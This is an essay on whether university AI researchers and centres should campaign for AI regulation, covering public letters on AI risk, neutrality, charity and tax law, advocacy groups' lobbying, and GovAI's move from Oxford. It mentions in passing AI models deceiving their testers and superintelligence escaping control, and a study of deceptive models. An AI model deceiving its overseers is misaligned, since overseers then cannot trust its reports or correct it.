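An engineer who discovers that a bridge is unsafe ought to tell the people who are about to cross it. The duty is especially strong if they could die, if they cannot find out for themselves and if the engineer risks little by telling them. Researchers who fear a catastrophe from AI can reasonably think they are in the engineer's position. Few voters or legislators can judge whether a model is deceiving its testers. Many of the people who can judge work for the companies that sell the models, and they have more to lose by speaking than a professor with a permanent post.

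Recommending a law goes a step further than warning people. Someone who hears that a bridge is unsafe can take another route, but nobody can individually avoid a superintelligent system that has escaped control. If only governments can remove the danger, a warning is of limited use unless somebody also says what governments should do. Lawyers have a similar written duty. The American Bar Association's model rules, which Barry and Karin quote, say that lawyers should "employ that knowledge in reform of the law".

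Supporters of early action also argue that waiting for better evidence could be disastrous. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec interviewed people who had signed a public letter on AI that spring. Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, told them that many people take the pragmatic view that "you need the first catastrophe to regulate it". Benjamin Rosman, of the University of the Witwatersrand, considered that view dangerous. Developers normally release software, see what goes wrong and revise it, but he thought that with AI there might be only one chance to get something right.

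Stuart Russell has raised the risks of AI for decades. The first edition of his standard AI textbook, published in 1995, had a section on what would happen if the field succeeded. Yoshua Bengio took up the subject later, after the release of ChatGPT in 2022 convinced him that human-level AI might be much closer than he had assumed. In Hardin's announcement of the 2025 statement on superintelligence, Russell says that the technology, according to its developers, "has a significant chance to cause human extinction". Bengio says that scientists must work out how to design systems that are incapable of harming people, and that the public needs "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future". On this view, a scientist who campaigns is trying to give voters a decision that a few companies now make.

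### The three public letters

Bengio and Russell both signed the three best-known public letters on AI risk, which ask for very different things.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable", and that governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. The letter also called on governments to create new regulators, track large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm caused by AI, and fund technical safety research.

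The second letter, released on 30 May 2023, was a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the organisers wanted to make it easier for people to voice concerns about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared those concerns. Because the sentence was so general and asked for no particular action, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it along with academics who had just asked their companies to pause.

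The statement of 22 October 2025 went furthest, because it called for a prohibition with no fixed end date.

| Letter | What it asked for | Would it need a law? | Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | Only if the laboratories refused, though its wider agenda would | 31,810 |
| May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | No | Hundreds at its release |
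| October 2025 | A prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Yes | 134,015 by August 2026 |

Only the May 2023 letter shows even roughly how many academics signed. Its signatories at release included more than 100 professors of AI, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says the organisers verified signatures by email or personal contact. The Future of Life Institute's totals don't separate professors from other signatories. When the 2025 total stood at 71,390, it included 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

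Professors who sign an open letter also do not always agree with what it says. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, many of them academics, and 37 took part. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong.

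The signatories interviewed had signed mainly to get attention. Some wanted regulators to act, and Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The sample is small and self-selected, and the researchers deliberately added signatories from their own university, so the proportions may not hold for other signatories. But the interviews show that some eminent people signed a text they largely rejected.

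Signatories of the 2025 statement disagree about what it means. One scientist who signed it described it in Asia Times as "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban", but Russell says it is not a ban in the usual sense.

This is awkward for the duty to warn, which is surely a duty to warn accurately. Rosman's defence was that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so you weigh it up and sign if the general sentiment is right. That rule is sensible for a citizen signing a petition, but less satisfactory for a professor whose signature matters because readers take it as an expert's judgement. An academic who wants to support a joint letter could largely solve the problem by publishing a page explaining which parts they accept and why.

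### Expertise in AI and expertise in legislation

A more general objection is that knowing about AI does not qualify someone to write laws. Bengio can tell a committee how a model learns and why its makers cannot fully predict what it will do. But economists, lawyers and diplomats are the people to ask whether a licensing law would protect large companies from smaller rivals, or whether China would observe a treaty. The pause letter set a technical threshold for its moratorium but did not explain what legal powers a government would use to impose one. The Future of Life Institute published separate policy recommendations three weeks later.

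The advocates' best answer is that nobody in the debate has all the relevant expertise. Legislators will decide anyway, and if AI researchers stay away, most of the technical advice will come from companies with money at stake. Researchers can also work with experts in other fields, as Bengio and Russell did when they supported California's SB 1047 jointly with the law professor Lawrence Lessig.

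The objection is a good reason for researchers to distinguish their findings from their opinions, and to be more careful when commenting on a bill's details than on its general aim. An AI scientist is well placed to say that outsiders should be able to test powerful models, but has no special knowledge of whether the penalty for refusing should be a fine or the loss of a licence.

The duty to warn has two other limits. First, it falls on individuals, so a researcher could fulfil it at the weekend without using a university title. Supporters of advocacy can reply that the title gives listeners a reason to take the warning seriously, and that preparing good evidence for a committee takes working time. Second, the duty also applies to colleagues who disagree. A professor who believes the danger is remote, and that a ban would cause deaths by delaying new medicines, has just as much reason to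 speak out. A university that treats advocacy for a ban as part of the job must do the same for advocacy against it.

### Silence as a decision

The duty to warn falls on individuals, whereas the AAUP's 2025 statement on institutional neutrality is mostly about universities and their departments. In it, the AAUP disputes that a university becomes neutral by saying nothing.

The AAUP traces institutional neutrality to the decades around 1900, when businessmen and politicians wanted to get rid of reform-minded professors and thought their donations entitled them to do so. In 1901 William Rainey Harper, the president of the University of Chicago, declared that professors who spoke in public gave only their own opinions, and that the university itself was never "a disputant on either side". The AAUP regards this position as a political tactic to protect a university whose scientific and reformist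 values were themselves controversial. In the 1960s the pressure came from students, and universities used neutrality to refuse their demands.

In 1969, after protests against the Vietnam War, the AAUP's council reported that it was "divided" on the question. A year later, the AAUP's annual meeting resolved that neutrality about particular policies "does not sanction neutrality toward society's need for public policy itself". A university that followed this distinction could say that powerful AI needs some form of regulation without supporting any particular bill.

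The AAUP's 2025 statement concludes that neutrality is neither necessary for academic freedom nor incompatible with it. The AAUP rejects the Kalven committee's claim that a university cannot reach a collective position without inhibiting dissent, and points out that the committee itself reached one although a member partly dissented. Following the law professor Robert Post, the AAUP treats the effect of official statements on dissent as an empirical question, and expects the answer to depend on the subject, the wording and how well the university protects people who disagree.

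It also argues that universities take sides when they choose investments, open or close research centres, and decide whom to hire. A university that owned shares in an AI company and bought its chatbot for every student would have a stake in how governments regulate that company, even if its president never mentioned the subject.

The AAUP is more sympathetic to statements by departments and centres than to statements by presidents, because the members of a department may be experts on the subject. It says that banning such statements "potentially deprives society of the collective voice of experts". But it accepts that dissenters feel more pressure to conform in a department than in a whole university, and suggests anonymous votes to reduce that pressure. If an AI centre voted by 19 to 11 to support a ban on superintelligence and published the figures, readers would learn that a large minority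 of its experts disagreed. A secret ballot would still do little to protect a junior researcher who wanted to criticise the decision openly.

Defenders of neutrality can accept much of this. A university that says nothing about an AI bill has made a decision, but it has not opposed the bill. It also has to stay silent on most public questions, because no institution could study them all. The argument about silence is strongest when the university's own conduct is in question, as with the shares and the chatbot, and even Kalven's committee made an exception for some such decisions. The AAUP does not tell universities to campaign either.

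### Advocacy as a public benefit

English judges say they cannot tell whether a change in the law would benefit the public. In *Charities and politics* (2024), the legal scholars Norton and Harding argued that political advocacy can benefit the public whether or not the change it seeks is a good one. They call this an indirect or "process" benefit. Advocates give people information about proposed laws, encourage them to answer consultations, help hold the government to account, and may speak for groups who struggle to be heard. In *Assessing the political purpose doctrine and the perennial problem of charities*, a shorter account of their argument, they add that charities often have expertise that can improve legislation.

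Charity law already accepts indirect benefits in other areas. A court held that a choral society benefited the public by "raising the artistic taste of the country". By similar reasoning, campaigns for and against a ban on superintelligence could both benefit the public by improving the debate, and a judge would not have to decide which side was right.

Norton and Harding would impose two constraints. The first is altruism, which means the advocate must seek a public good and not a private advantage such as a subsidy. A campaign to prevent human extinction easily meets this test. The pause letter's request for public funding of safety research is a less clear case, since some signatories might have received the money, although the public could benefit too. A centre that lobbied mainly for larger grants to itself would probably fail the test.

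The second constraint is that both the aim and the manner of the advocacy must be consistent with liberal democratic values. Norton and Harding's example of a bad aim is that of Family First, a New Zealand group that sought to remove legal recognition and support from non-traditional families. One of the judges in its case also criticised its manner, finding its advocacy too one-sided to help people make up their own minds. By contrast, a New Zealand court accepted that a trust promoting public broadcasting in a "balanced and measured manner" was charitable.

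Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence could easily fall short in the manner of their advocacy, though the aim is not illiberal in itself. A poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement found that only 5 per cent of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development, while 64 per cent thought that superintelligence should wait until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. In Hardin's announcement, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, because somebody can reject unregulated development and still want their country to build superintelligence first, and others may have had no opinion. A university centre that published such a claim would misinform the people it was supposed to help.

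Critics of the constraint on manner say it favours polite, established voices over marginalised people, who may need to be angry to be noticed. Norton and Harding acknowledge the problem. It is not serious for professors, who can usually get a hearing without anger and have a professional obligation to present evidence fairly.

Norton and Harding concede the weakest point in their argument, that indirect benefits "will ordinarily not be sufficient in themselves" to meet charity law's test of public benefit. They also worry that a looser rule would admit a large number of new charitable purposes. Their article proposes a reform rather than describing the law in England. A university doesn't need the reform, but it can use the argument more modestly, to explain why evidence-based advocacy by its staff might be a public service even when nobody knows whether their proposal is right.

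### Rewards for influencing policy

British universities also have a financial reason to want their research to change policy. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), a periodic national assessment of university research, guides the distribution of about £2 billion of public money a year. In the 2021 exercise, a quarter of each result depended on "impact", the effect of research outside universities, which officially included effects on public policy and the prevention of harm. Universities submitted case studies as evidence. If a centre's research on deceptive AI models led Parliament to require safety tests, its university could cite the new law in a case study and might receive more funding. Telling the centre to keep out of politics would discourage the policy impact that the government pays for.

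The conflict is smaller than it appears, because the REF rewards the influence of research and not campaigning as such. A case study must show that research of a certain quality from the university made a difference. Giving evidence to a select committee could count for a good deal if ministers acted on it, but signing a public letter would count for little without a study behind it. Neutrality policies restrict official positions, so a neutral university can still claim credit in a case study for a law that one of its professors helped to bring about, even if the university took no position on it.

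A financial reward also does not show that the advocacy is right, because assessors judge how far an effect reached and how significant it was, not whether the policy was wise. The REF can recognise research that persuades a government to drop a bad idea, but a new law is usually easier to document than one that never passed. A researcher who needs a case study therefore has some incentive to propose what ministers are already inclined to do, and ministers may be less willing to accept a ban on superintelligence than a modest reporting rule.

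## The case for leaving campaigns to separate organisations

Some people accept that AI may need new laws and that somebody should campaign for them, but don't think universities should do it. A university centre would study the danger and publish its findings, and a separate advocacy group would use them to press for legislation. Researchers could still sign letters in their own names, volunteer for a group at weekends, or resign and work for one.

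Research and campaigning need different habits. Suppose a centre finds that a new model deceives its testers less often than the last one did, and Parliament is about to vote on a bill that the centre's researchers like. A good researcher would publish the result promptly, whereas a good campaigner would talk about something else until the vote was over. Someone who tries to do both jobs will probably do one of them badly. Legislators also have a reason to discount a report if they know that its author runs the campaign.

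Separation helps the campaigners too. An advocacy group's members already share its aims, so its director can concede part of a bill to save the rest, or criticise a minister by name, without first persuading a university council. The group can also hire people who know how bills get through a legislature, which most computer scientists don't. Campaigning through a separate group also avoids having to decide whether a ban on superintelligence would advance education.

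### The legal forms

| Form | Lobbying | Backing candidates | Gifts from individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent 501(c)(3) organisation | Limited | Never | Deductible |
| 501(c)(4) organisation | Unlimited, if it serves the organisation's purpose | Allowed, but not as the main activity | Not deductible as charitable gifts |
| Super PAC | Exists for elections | Unlimited spending, without coordinating with candidates | Not deductible |
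| UK charity | Allowed in support of its purposes | Never | Gift Aid |
| UK non-charitable company | Unlimited | Allowed within electoral law | No Gift Aid |

An independent 501(c)(3) organisation is subject to the same lobbying limits as a private university, but it does not share its allowance with a medical school and the university's lobbyists. It also decides for itself whether to elect the expenditure test.

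A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby far more freely than a charity. According to the IRS, lobbying can be its "sole or primary activity", as long as the legislation is relevant to its programmes. However, its donors lose the charitable deduction. Aprill (2019), in *Examining the Landscape of 501c4 Social Welfare Organizations*, calls this loss a "tax price", though in reference to the freedom to take part in elections. Because deductible gifts cost donors less, lobbying through a charity is cheaper until the charity reaches its lobbying limit.

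The IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations* explains that a business can sometimes deduct a gift to a 501(c)(4) as an ordinary business expense. However, separate rules deny the deduction for lobbying. The organisation may have to warn donors that their gifts are not deductible. If it collects membership dues, it may also have to tell members what share of their dues pays for lobbying, or pay a tax itself.

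A 501(c)(4) may support candidates as long as this is not its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). Aprill reports that some organisations take this to mean they may devote up to 49 per cent of their activities to elections, but cites a 2016 study by the Urban Institute, a research group, that disputes how prominent politics is among 501(c)(4)s in general.

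An incorporated group needs a political action committee (PAC) to give money directly to candidates for Congress. The PAC raises voluntary contributions within legal limits. PACs and super PACs have to name their donors publicly, but a 501(c)(4) usually doesn't have to. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* suggests that this relative anonymity may explain why 501(c)(4)s have become more involved in campaigns.

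Campaigners need to choose a legal form early, because a charity that loses its 501(c)(3) status for lobbying too much cannot then become a 501(c)(4).

### An American charity and its action fund

Many American charities work with a sister organisation, often called an action fund, that has 501(c)(4) status. The charity does research and education with tax-deductible gifts, and the action fund lobbies with other money. The Supreme Court relied on this option when it upheld the lobbying limit in *Regan v Taxation with Representation*. The court noted that the IRS apparently required only that the two bodies incorporate separately and keep records showing that deductible gifts did not pay for the lobbying.

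The records matter most when the two bodies share staff. Suppose a charity and its action fund share an office and a policy director who earns $150,000. If the director spends 40 per cent of their time lobbying for the action fund, the fund should pay $60,000 of the salary and a fair share of the rent. The director should keep timesheets to justify how the costs are split.

The action fund can give money to the charity freely, but the charity has to be careful when giving money to the action fund. The charity can make a grant that the action fund may use only for charitable work, such as research. If it instead gave $100,000 without restrictions, and the action fund spent $300,000 on lobbying that year, the whole grant could count towards the charity's own $250,000 allowance under the expenditure test. The charity also has to make sure that none of its money supports a candidate.

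### British companies and charities

A British group that exists to change the law can form a company limited by guarantee. Such a company has no shareholders, and its members promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it fails. Many charities have the same legal form, so the form doesn't show whether a body is a charity. A non-charitable company may have any lawful purpose, including getting a single Act of Parliament passed.

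In exchange, it gives up Gift Aid, the guaranteed reduction in business rates and a charity's tax exemptions on investment income.

The London Initiative for Safe AI shows that work on AI safety can be charitable. It was registered in January 2025, according to OpenCharities' *Safe AI London Ltd*, and its first object is to advance education in AI safety. ControlAI has chosen to be a non-charitable company. It says it has drafted bills for the UK and the US, and a body formed to get particular bills passed would have a political purpose.

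A charity and a non-charitable company can also work as a pair. The Charity Commission's 2019 guidance on such links restated existing law under six principles. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that, under the guidance, a close connection is not a problem in itself. But according to Deloitte's *Charity technical briefings*, the trustees must ensure that the charity's resources are "never used to advance non-charitable agendas".

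The charity can still pay for some of the company's work. If it promotes independent research on AI, it could fund the company to campaign for researchers' access to powerful models, because the charity could lawfully run that campaign itself. It could not pay for an advertisement supporting a candidate, or cover the company's general costs, since these would include work outside the charity's purposes.

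Mondaq's *Charities and non-charities can develop a healthy partnership* describes the practical demands as "resource-heavy". They include checks on the company before any grant, separate finances and regular reviews of the relationship. The public must also be able to tell the two bodies apart. ICAEW's *Registering and operating a charity*, from the Commission's registration staff, includes this among the questions for new applicants. The Commission's consultation draft, *Charities that are connected with non-charitable organisations*, had separate advice on shared names, websites and data. A campaign company that used a university centre's name and logo would therefore be a poor way to keep the university out of politics.

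### How AI advocacy groups are organised

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, is a 501(c)(3) organisation and has an action fund. Cause IQ, which summarises nonprofits' tax filings, dates the fund to July 2023, less than two months after the statement. In its first few months, the fund raised $718,870, spent $139,139 and employed two people while it sought 501(c)(4) status.

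Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* puts the action fund's federal lobbying in 2025 at about $420,000, made up of $310,000 of in-house spending and $110,000 for the law firm Michael Best. The wiki's own automated check could not confirm the total, which may count the $110,000 twice because organisations with in-house lobbyists must include payments to outside firms in the figure they report.

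The Future of Life Institute lobbies as a 501(c)(3). Its federal lobbying through the law firm Dentons totalled about $450,000 by March 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. Longterm Wiki reports that the institute spent $17.4 million across all its work in 2024. If it has elected the expenditure test, its lobbying allowance is at or near the $1 million annual maximum, so the full $450,000 would fit within a single year's allowance.

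But the federal reports leave out lobbying of state legislatures and most appeals to the public, which do count as lobbying under tax law. The multimillion-dollar campaign that the institute launched in February 2026 could exceed the $250,000 grassroots limit if its advertisements asked people to contact legislators about particular bills. To stay within that limit, the institute would have to keep most of the campaign to general public education or have another body pay for it.

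Encode, which campaigns for state and federal AI laws, is a 501(c)(4), according to Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*. It reported $50,000 in lobbying expenses in a July 2025 filing (U.S. Senate, 2025). Congress.wiki also records $90,000 over three filings for an outside firm, TheGroup DC. Encode has since hired another firm, HillNorth, and the latest filing showed no spending.

These federal figures do not include some of Encode's work. Between January and mid-March 2026, Encode and another group, the Secure AI Project, spent nearly $50,000 lobbying in Nebraska for a law that would make companies publish safety plans for their chatbots, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. The newspaper called this a considerable sum for one state.

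ControlAI has no charitable arm. It is a 501(c)(4) in the US and a non-charitable company in the UK, so it can work on the same campaign in both countries without having to limit its lobbying. About three full-time advisers brief British politicians for it, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Britain doesn't require organisations to publish what they spend on their own lobbyists, so there is no official British figure to compare with the American ones.

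PauseAI is a group of separate national bodies. PauseAI Global is a Dutch foundation that aims to mitigate "the most catastrophic risks of AI", and PauseAI's *Legal Information* states that the foundation has had Dutch charitable tax status since February 2024. PauseAI US explained on the funding site Manifund that it is a separate entity partly because it lobbies and has to follow American law closely.

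PauseAI US became a 501(c)(3), although lobbying is central to its work. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, its executive director, Holly Elmore, said it was also electing the expenditure test and setting up a 501(c)(4) action fund. Before it had its own status, it could seek foundation grants through a fiscal sponsor, Manifund, an existing charity that received and oversaw its money. Elmore expected the paperwork could take more than a year and a half, so this route may be too slow for a researcher who wants to start a campaign before the next vote.

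The group's small budget makes its lobbying limits tight. One appeal raised $100,000, which the group described as more than a third of its funding needs for 2025, so it presumably expected to spend less than $300,000 that year. It could have spent at most $60,000 on lobbying, including at most $15,000 on urging the public to contact legislators. Volunteers' unpaid time does not count, so a volunteer movement can still do a lot of lobbying as a charity, but an expensive advertising campaign would have to go through its action fund.

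The AI Policy Network, another social welfare organisation, lobbies Congress about uncontrolled superintelligence. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* lists a total of $130,000 across four lobbying filings, all through one firm.

All these sums are small compared with the AI companies' spending. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That is more than four times the higher estimate for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in all of 2025. *Generative Influence*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked at least partly on AI in 2025. Professional campaigners have a better chance than a university centre of getting attention among so many lobbyists, though they too have far less money than the companies.

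Public First Action is the main example of a group with the legal powers it needs to campaign in elections. It is a 501(c)(4) with ties to three political committees, one Republican, one Democratic and one bipartisan. It had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). A university that took part in such a structure would risk its tax exemption.

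### GovAI's departure from Oxford

GovAI began at Yale in 2016 and moved to Oxford in 2018 as part of the Future of Humanity Institute. It left in 2021 because its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The university said Dafoe could not hold both posts, and GovAI said its status as an Oxford centre depended on his doing so. The team had already considered starting a nonprofit, which would have "much lower administrative overhead" and could do more kinds of work. Most of GovAI's members were also employed elsewhere by then.

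GovAI did not leave in order to campaign. When asked at the time whether GovAI would still study the regulation of AI companies, a staff member said it would, but that its policy work had "seldom passed judgment" on whether there should be more or less regulation. After the move, GovAI used its new flexibility mainly to expand its training and other support for researchers.

GovAI also did not become fully independent at once. Its first fiscal sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports people trying to do the most good, and it worked in the same Oxford building as its old institute. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation. It spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024. As a 501(c)(3), it still cannot back candidates, and under the expenditure test it could spend up to about $745,000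 of its 2025 budget on lobbying.

In practice GovAI mostly gives advice. One of its directors served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it has lent staff to the British government. GovAI's growth is good evidence that research on AI policy can thrive outside a university, but we can't infer much from it about whether campaigning should move out too, because GovAI doesn't run the kind of public campaign that ControlAI does.

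The move also removed an outside check on conflicts of interest. Oxford had refused to let a DeepMind employee run the centre, but the new nonprofit at first planned to make Dafoe its co-leader. A reader of the announcement objected that GovAI might be reluctant to recommend rules that would hurt Google's share price. By the time of the relaunch, Ben Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe was an adviser, titled president. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* policy required people with moderate or strong conflicts to withdraw from decisions, and those with strong ones to keep their opinions to themselves. These rules are sensible, but GovAI had to write and enforce them itself.

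### Shared people and shared funders

Sceptics doubt that organisations in such a small field are really separate. GovAI's five board members include a research professor at Cambridge, a researcher at an Oxford AI initiative and an assistant professor at George Washington University. That is normal for a research body, but Max Tegmark is both a professor at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. A newspaper reader who sees both titles is unlikely to know which organisation he is speaking for.

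Separate organisations can't prevent this confusion, but they make it clear who paid for and approved a campaign. Universities commonly require staff to declare outside roles, and they can refuse permission for any that conflict with the main job. It would also help if academics advised advocacy groups on research without voting on their campaigns. A centre's director should probably not run an advocacy group on the same subject, because the director decides which of the centre's researchers to keep.

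The overlap in funding is harder to deal with. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports GovAI and has also funded Berkeley's CHAI. The related Open Philanthropy Action Fund has its own lobbyists. According to Legis1, it filed two lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000, though these may describe the same money. Neither report listed what the lobbying was about. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns and funds research at Chicago. Someone who distrusts these funders can reasonably see the research and the lobbying as parts of one project.

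But a shared funder does not necessarily control the results. If a centre can publish whatever it finds and keep its grant when the findings disappoint the donor, the donor's other interests matter much less. Elmore says that Open Philanthropy would not fund PauseAI US "for political reasons". If Elmore is right, large donors may prefer research to protest, and relying on separate groups to campaign could leave some of them very short of money.

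Donors to a 501(c)(4) can also be hard to identify. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues that this becomes a serious problem when a 501(c)(4) passes money to super PACs, which would otherwise have to disclose who funds them. Public First Action was the only AI group it had found doing this. Anthropic, an AI company with a commercial interest in how governments regulate its rivals, gave Public First Action $20 million. That gift is public, but smaller donors' names may not be. An advocacy group could answer this criticism by publishing a list of its large donors, even though the law doesn't require one.

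### Whether campaigners would lose the experts

If researchers stay away from campaigns, campaigners may get the science wrong. A group under pressure to raise money can easily turn one alarming test result into a claim about all AI models, and its staff may not know enough to notice the mistake. Legislators may also hear less from people who have run the tests independently.

Advocacy groups can hire some expertise, as ControlAI has by employing policy researchers. They can also read what universities publish and ask the researchers to check a leaflet for mistakes. A centre that answered factual questions for anyone, including opponents of a bill, would be doing ordinary public education. It could also leave campaigns to others and still give evidence whenever a committee asked for it.

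An outside adviser has less power than an author, though. A professor who tells a campaign group that its advertisement is misleading can't stop the group from running it, whereas a centre's director could have stopped the centre from running the same one. The professor can correct the claim in public, and should be willing to even when the group is campaigning for a law the professor supports.

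## When a researcher's words count as the university's

All three views on what researchers should do depend on distinguishing a scholar's words from a university's. This is easy when a chemist marches against a war on a Saturday or a vice-chancellor writes to a minister on headed paper. It is much harder when the speaker directs a research centre, because a director has opinions as a scholar but also acts for the university daily as a manager.

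### The American rule

US tax law relies on agency law, the rules on when one person's acts count as another's. State laws on agency vary, so IRS staff apply what amounts to a federal version. IRS lawyers gave the fullest account of how it works for universities in a June 1971 memorandum, which an IRS training text for 1997 quotes at length.

A university can act only through people, so the lawyers separated what those people do officially from what they do privately. Trustees, administrators and academics have tasks under the university's bylaws and other rules, and the university is responsible for how they carry out those tasks. Anything else they do does not affect its tax exemption.

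People who exceed their authority don't normally commit the university. But if the university doesn't challenge what they did, "it impliedly ratifies the act". Suppose a junior researcher tells a Senate office, without permission, that the university supports a ban on superintelligence. The university can write to the office to correct the claim. If its president hears about the claim and does nothing, the IRS could treat the claim as the university's own.

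A second memorandum, from October 1971, covers organisations in general. It attributes three kinds of act to an organisation: those of officials with "actual or purported authority", those of agents within their authority, and those that the organisation ratifies. The word "purported" makes this stricter than the first memorandum, because the words of an official who wrongly claims to speak for the university might immediately count as the university's. It is uncertain whether a centre's director is an official in this sense. Both memoranda are internal legal advice, and the training text is not meant to be cited as authority, so a university can't rely on them as it could on a published ruling.

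### Newspapers, election courses and law clinics

The published rulings on universities are about students. In the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 72-513* (1972), a university gave a student newspaper office space, money and professors as advisers. The paper's editorials sometimes took sides on bills and candidates. The IRS decided that the editorials were not the university's acts because the student editors set the paper's policy by majority vote, neither the administration nor the advisers controlled it, and the paper printed a statement that the views were the students' own. In 1997 the IRS used the same reasoning for Northwestern University's student paper, according to FIRE.

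The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 72-512* (1972) went further, since the university itself required the political work. Students on a politics course had to spend 60 to 80 hours on a candidate's campaign and write a paper about it. They chose the candidate, and the university did not direct their work and was paid for any facilities they used in the campaign. The IRS held that the university was not a party to the students' political views.

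Barry and Karin doubt that these rulings would protect a law clinic. Legal ethics and student practice rules require professors to supervise clinic students closely, and a 1974 IRS ruling treats professors as the law school's agents while they do so. The students' lobbying therefore most likely counts as the university's.

No such rules apply to an AI centre. But if the centre's director assigns a policy brief to a postdoctoral researcher, edits it and sends it to a senator, the university has much the same control through its employee. A professor who writes a newspaper article without consulting anyone is more like the student editors, though, unlike them, the professor is on the payroll and may have a duty to explain research to the public.

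Academic freedom does not create an exemption from the lobbying limit, and Barry and Karin also reject an argument based on a university's lack of control over its law clinic. In 2012 New Jersey's Supreme Court exempted a Rutgers law clinic from the state's open records law, partly because not even the university controlled how the clinic's professors and students practised law. A clinic might claim exemption from the lobbying limit for the same reason. Barry and Karin reply that the clinic, unlike a private law firm, benefits from a tax exemption and deductible gifts, so it must accept the conditions that come with them. The same reply would apply to an AI centre that claimed exemption because of its intellectual independence.

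### Who is presumed to speak for whom

FIRE's *Policy Statement on Political Speech on Campus 2016* (2016) argues that professors should be presumed to speak for themselves, because academics disagree so much that it makes little sense to treat each one's words as the university's. FIRE thinks this presumption is weaker for administrators and department heads, and weakest for the most senior. A centre's director has a budget and staff, so is probably closer to a department head than to an ordinary professor.

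FIRE campaigns for free speech, and its presumption is an argument rather than an IRS rule. But it gives good examples of universities that were far more cautious than tax law required. In 2008 the University of Illinois told staff they could not wear a candidate's badge on campus, and the University of Oklahoma banned political humour from its email accounts.

Whether a university may discipline a researcher for speaking is a separate question. In *Garcetti v Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect public employees from discipline for what they say as part of their official duties. It left open whether this applied to scholarship and teaching. Since then, according to FIRE, the federal appeals court that covers California has protected academics' speech "related to scholarship or teaching". A Berkeley researcher's evidence on a bill could therefore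 count as the university's lobbying and still be speech the university is not allowed to punish. The First Amendment does not bind private universities, so their staff depend on their contracts for protection.

### An English charity and its academics

England has no equivalent of the American rulings on universities. The Charity Commission's guidance, CC9, forbids a charity to become a vehicle for a staff member's personal political views. But its example is of a chief executive who backs a candidate "in that capacity", which implies that the same person could do so as a private citizen. CC9 does not explain how a reader would tell the difference.

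Universities must also protect academics whose political views they are not allowed to promote. They have had a statutory duty to protect free speech since 1986, and the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 strengthened it. The government postponed the Act in July 2024, less than a week before the main duties were to begin, and brought those duties into force on 1 August 2025 (UK government, *The future of the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023*, 2025).

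A university's governing body must now take the steps that are reasonably practicable to secure lawful speech for its staff, students, members and visiting speakers. According to the Office for Students' *Regulatory advice 24*, it must have particular regard to the importance of free speech when it decides what is practicable. For academic staff, the duty includes academic freedom, which the Act defines as the freedom, within the law, to question received wisdom and put forward new ideas and controversial or unpopular opinions without risking their jobs, privileges or prospects of promotion. This freedom also covers subjects outside the academic's own, so a historian who calls for a ban on superintelligence has the same protection as a computer scientist.

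The Act restricts how a university may treat an academic who calls for a ban, while charity law restricts how the university may use its own name and money. A university can usually comply with both if it doesn't interfere with the academic or adopt the call as its own.

Charity law and the Act conflict over reputation. The Charity Commission expects trustees to consider it, whereas the Office for Students regards a university's reputation, and its "aims or values", as irrelevant to whether it must protect someone's speech. Bates Wells, a law firm that advises charities, criticises the regulator for this in *OfS revises freedom of speech guidance following Sussex v OfS* (2026), pointing out that a charity's most fundamental duty is to promote its aims. The regulator's revised guidance of 5 August 2026 accepts that charity law and the Act "could both be relevant factors", but gives little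 guidance on how to combine them.

Suppose a donor threatens to withdraw £2 million unless a centre's director takes their name off a letter. The Act should prevail over any financial reason the governors have for asking the director to comply, because a charity's trustees have no power to pursue its purposes by breaking a statute. The governors would have to accept the donor's anger unless they could show that protecting the director was not reasonably practicable, and losing one gift would be a weak argument for that.

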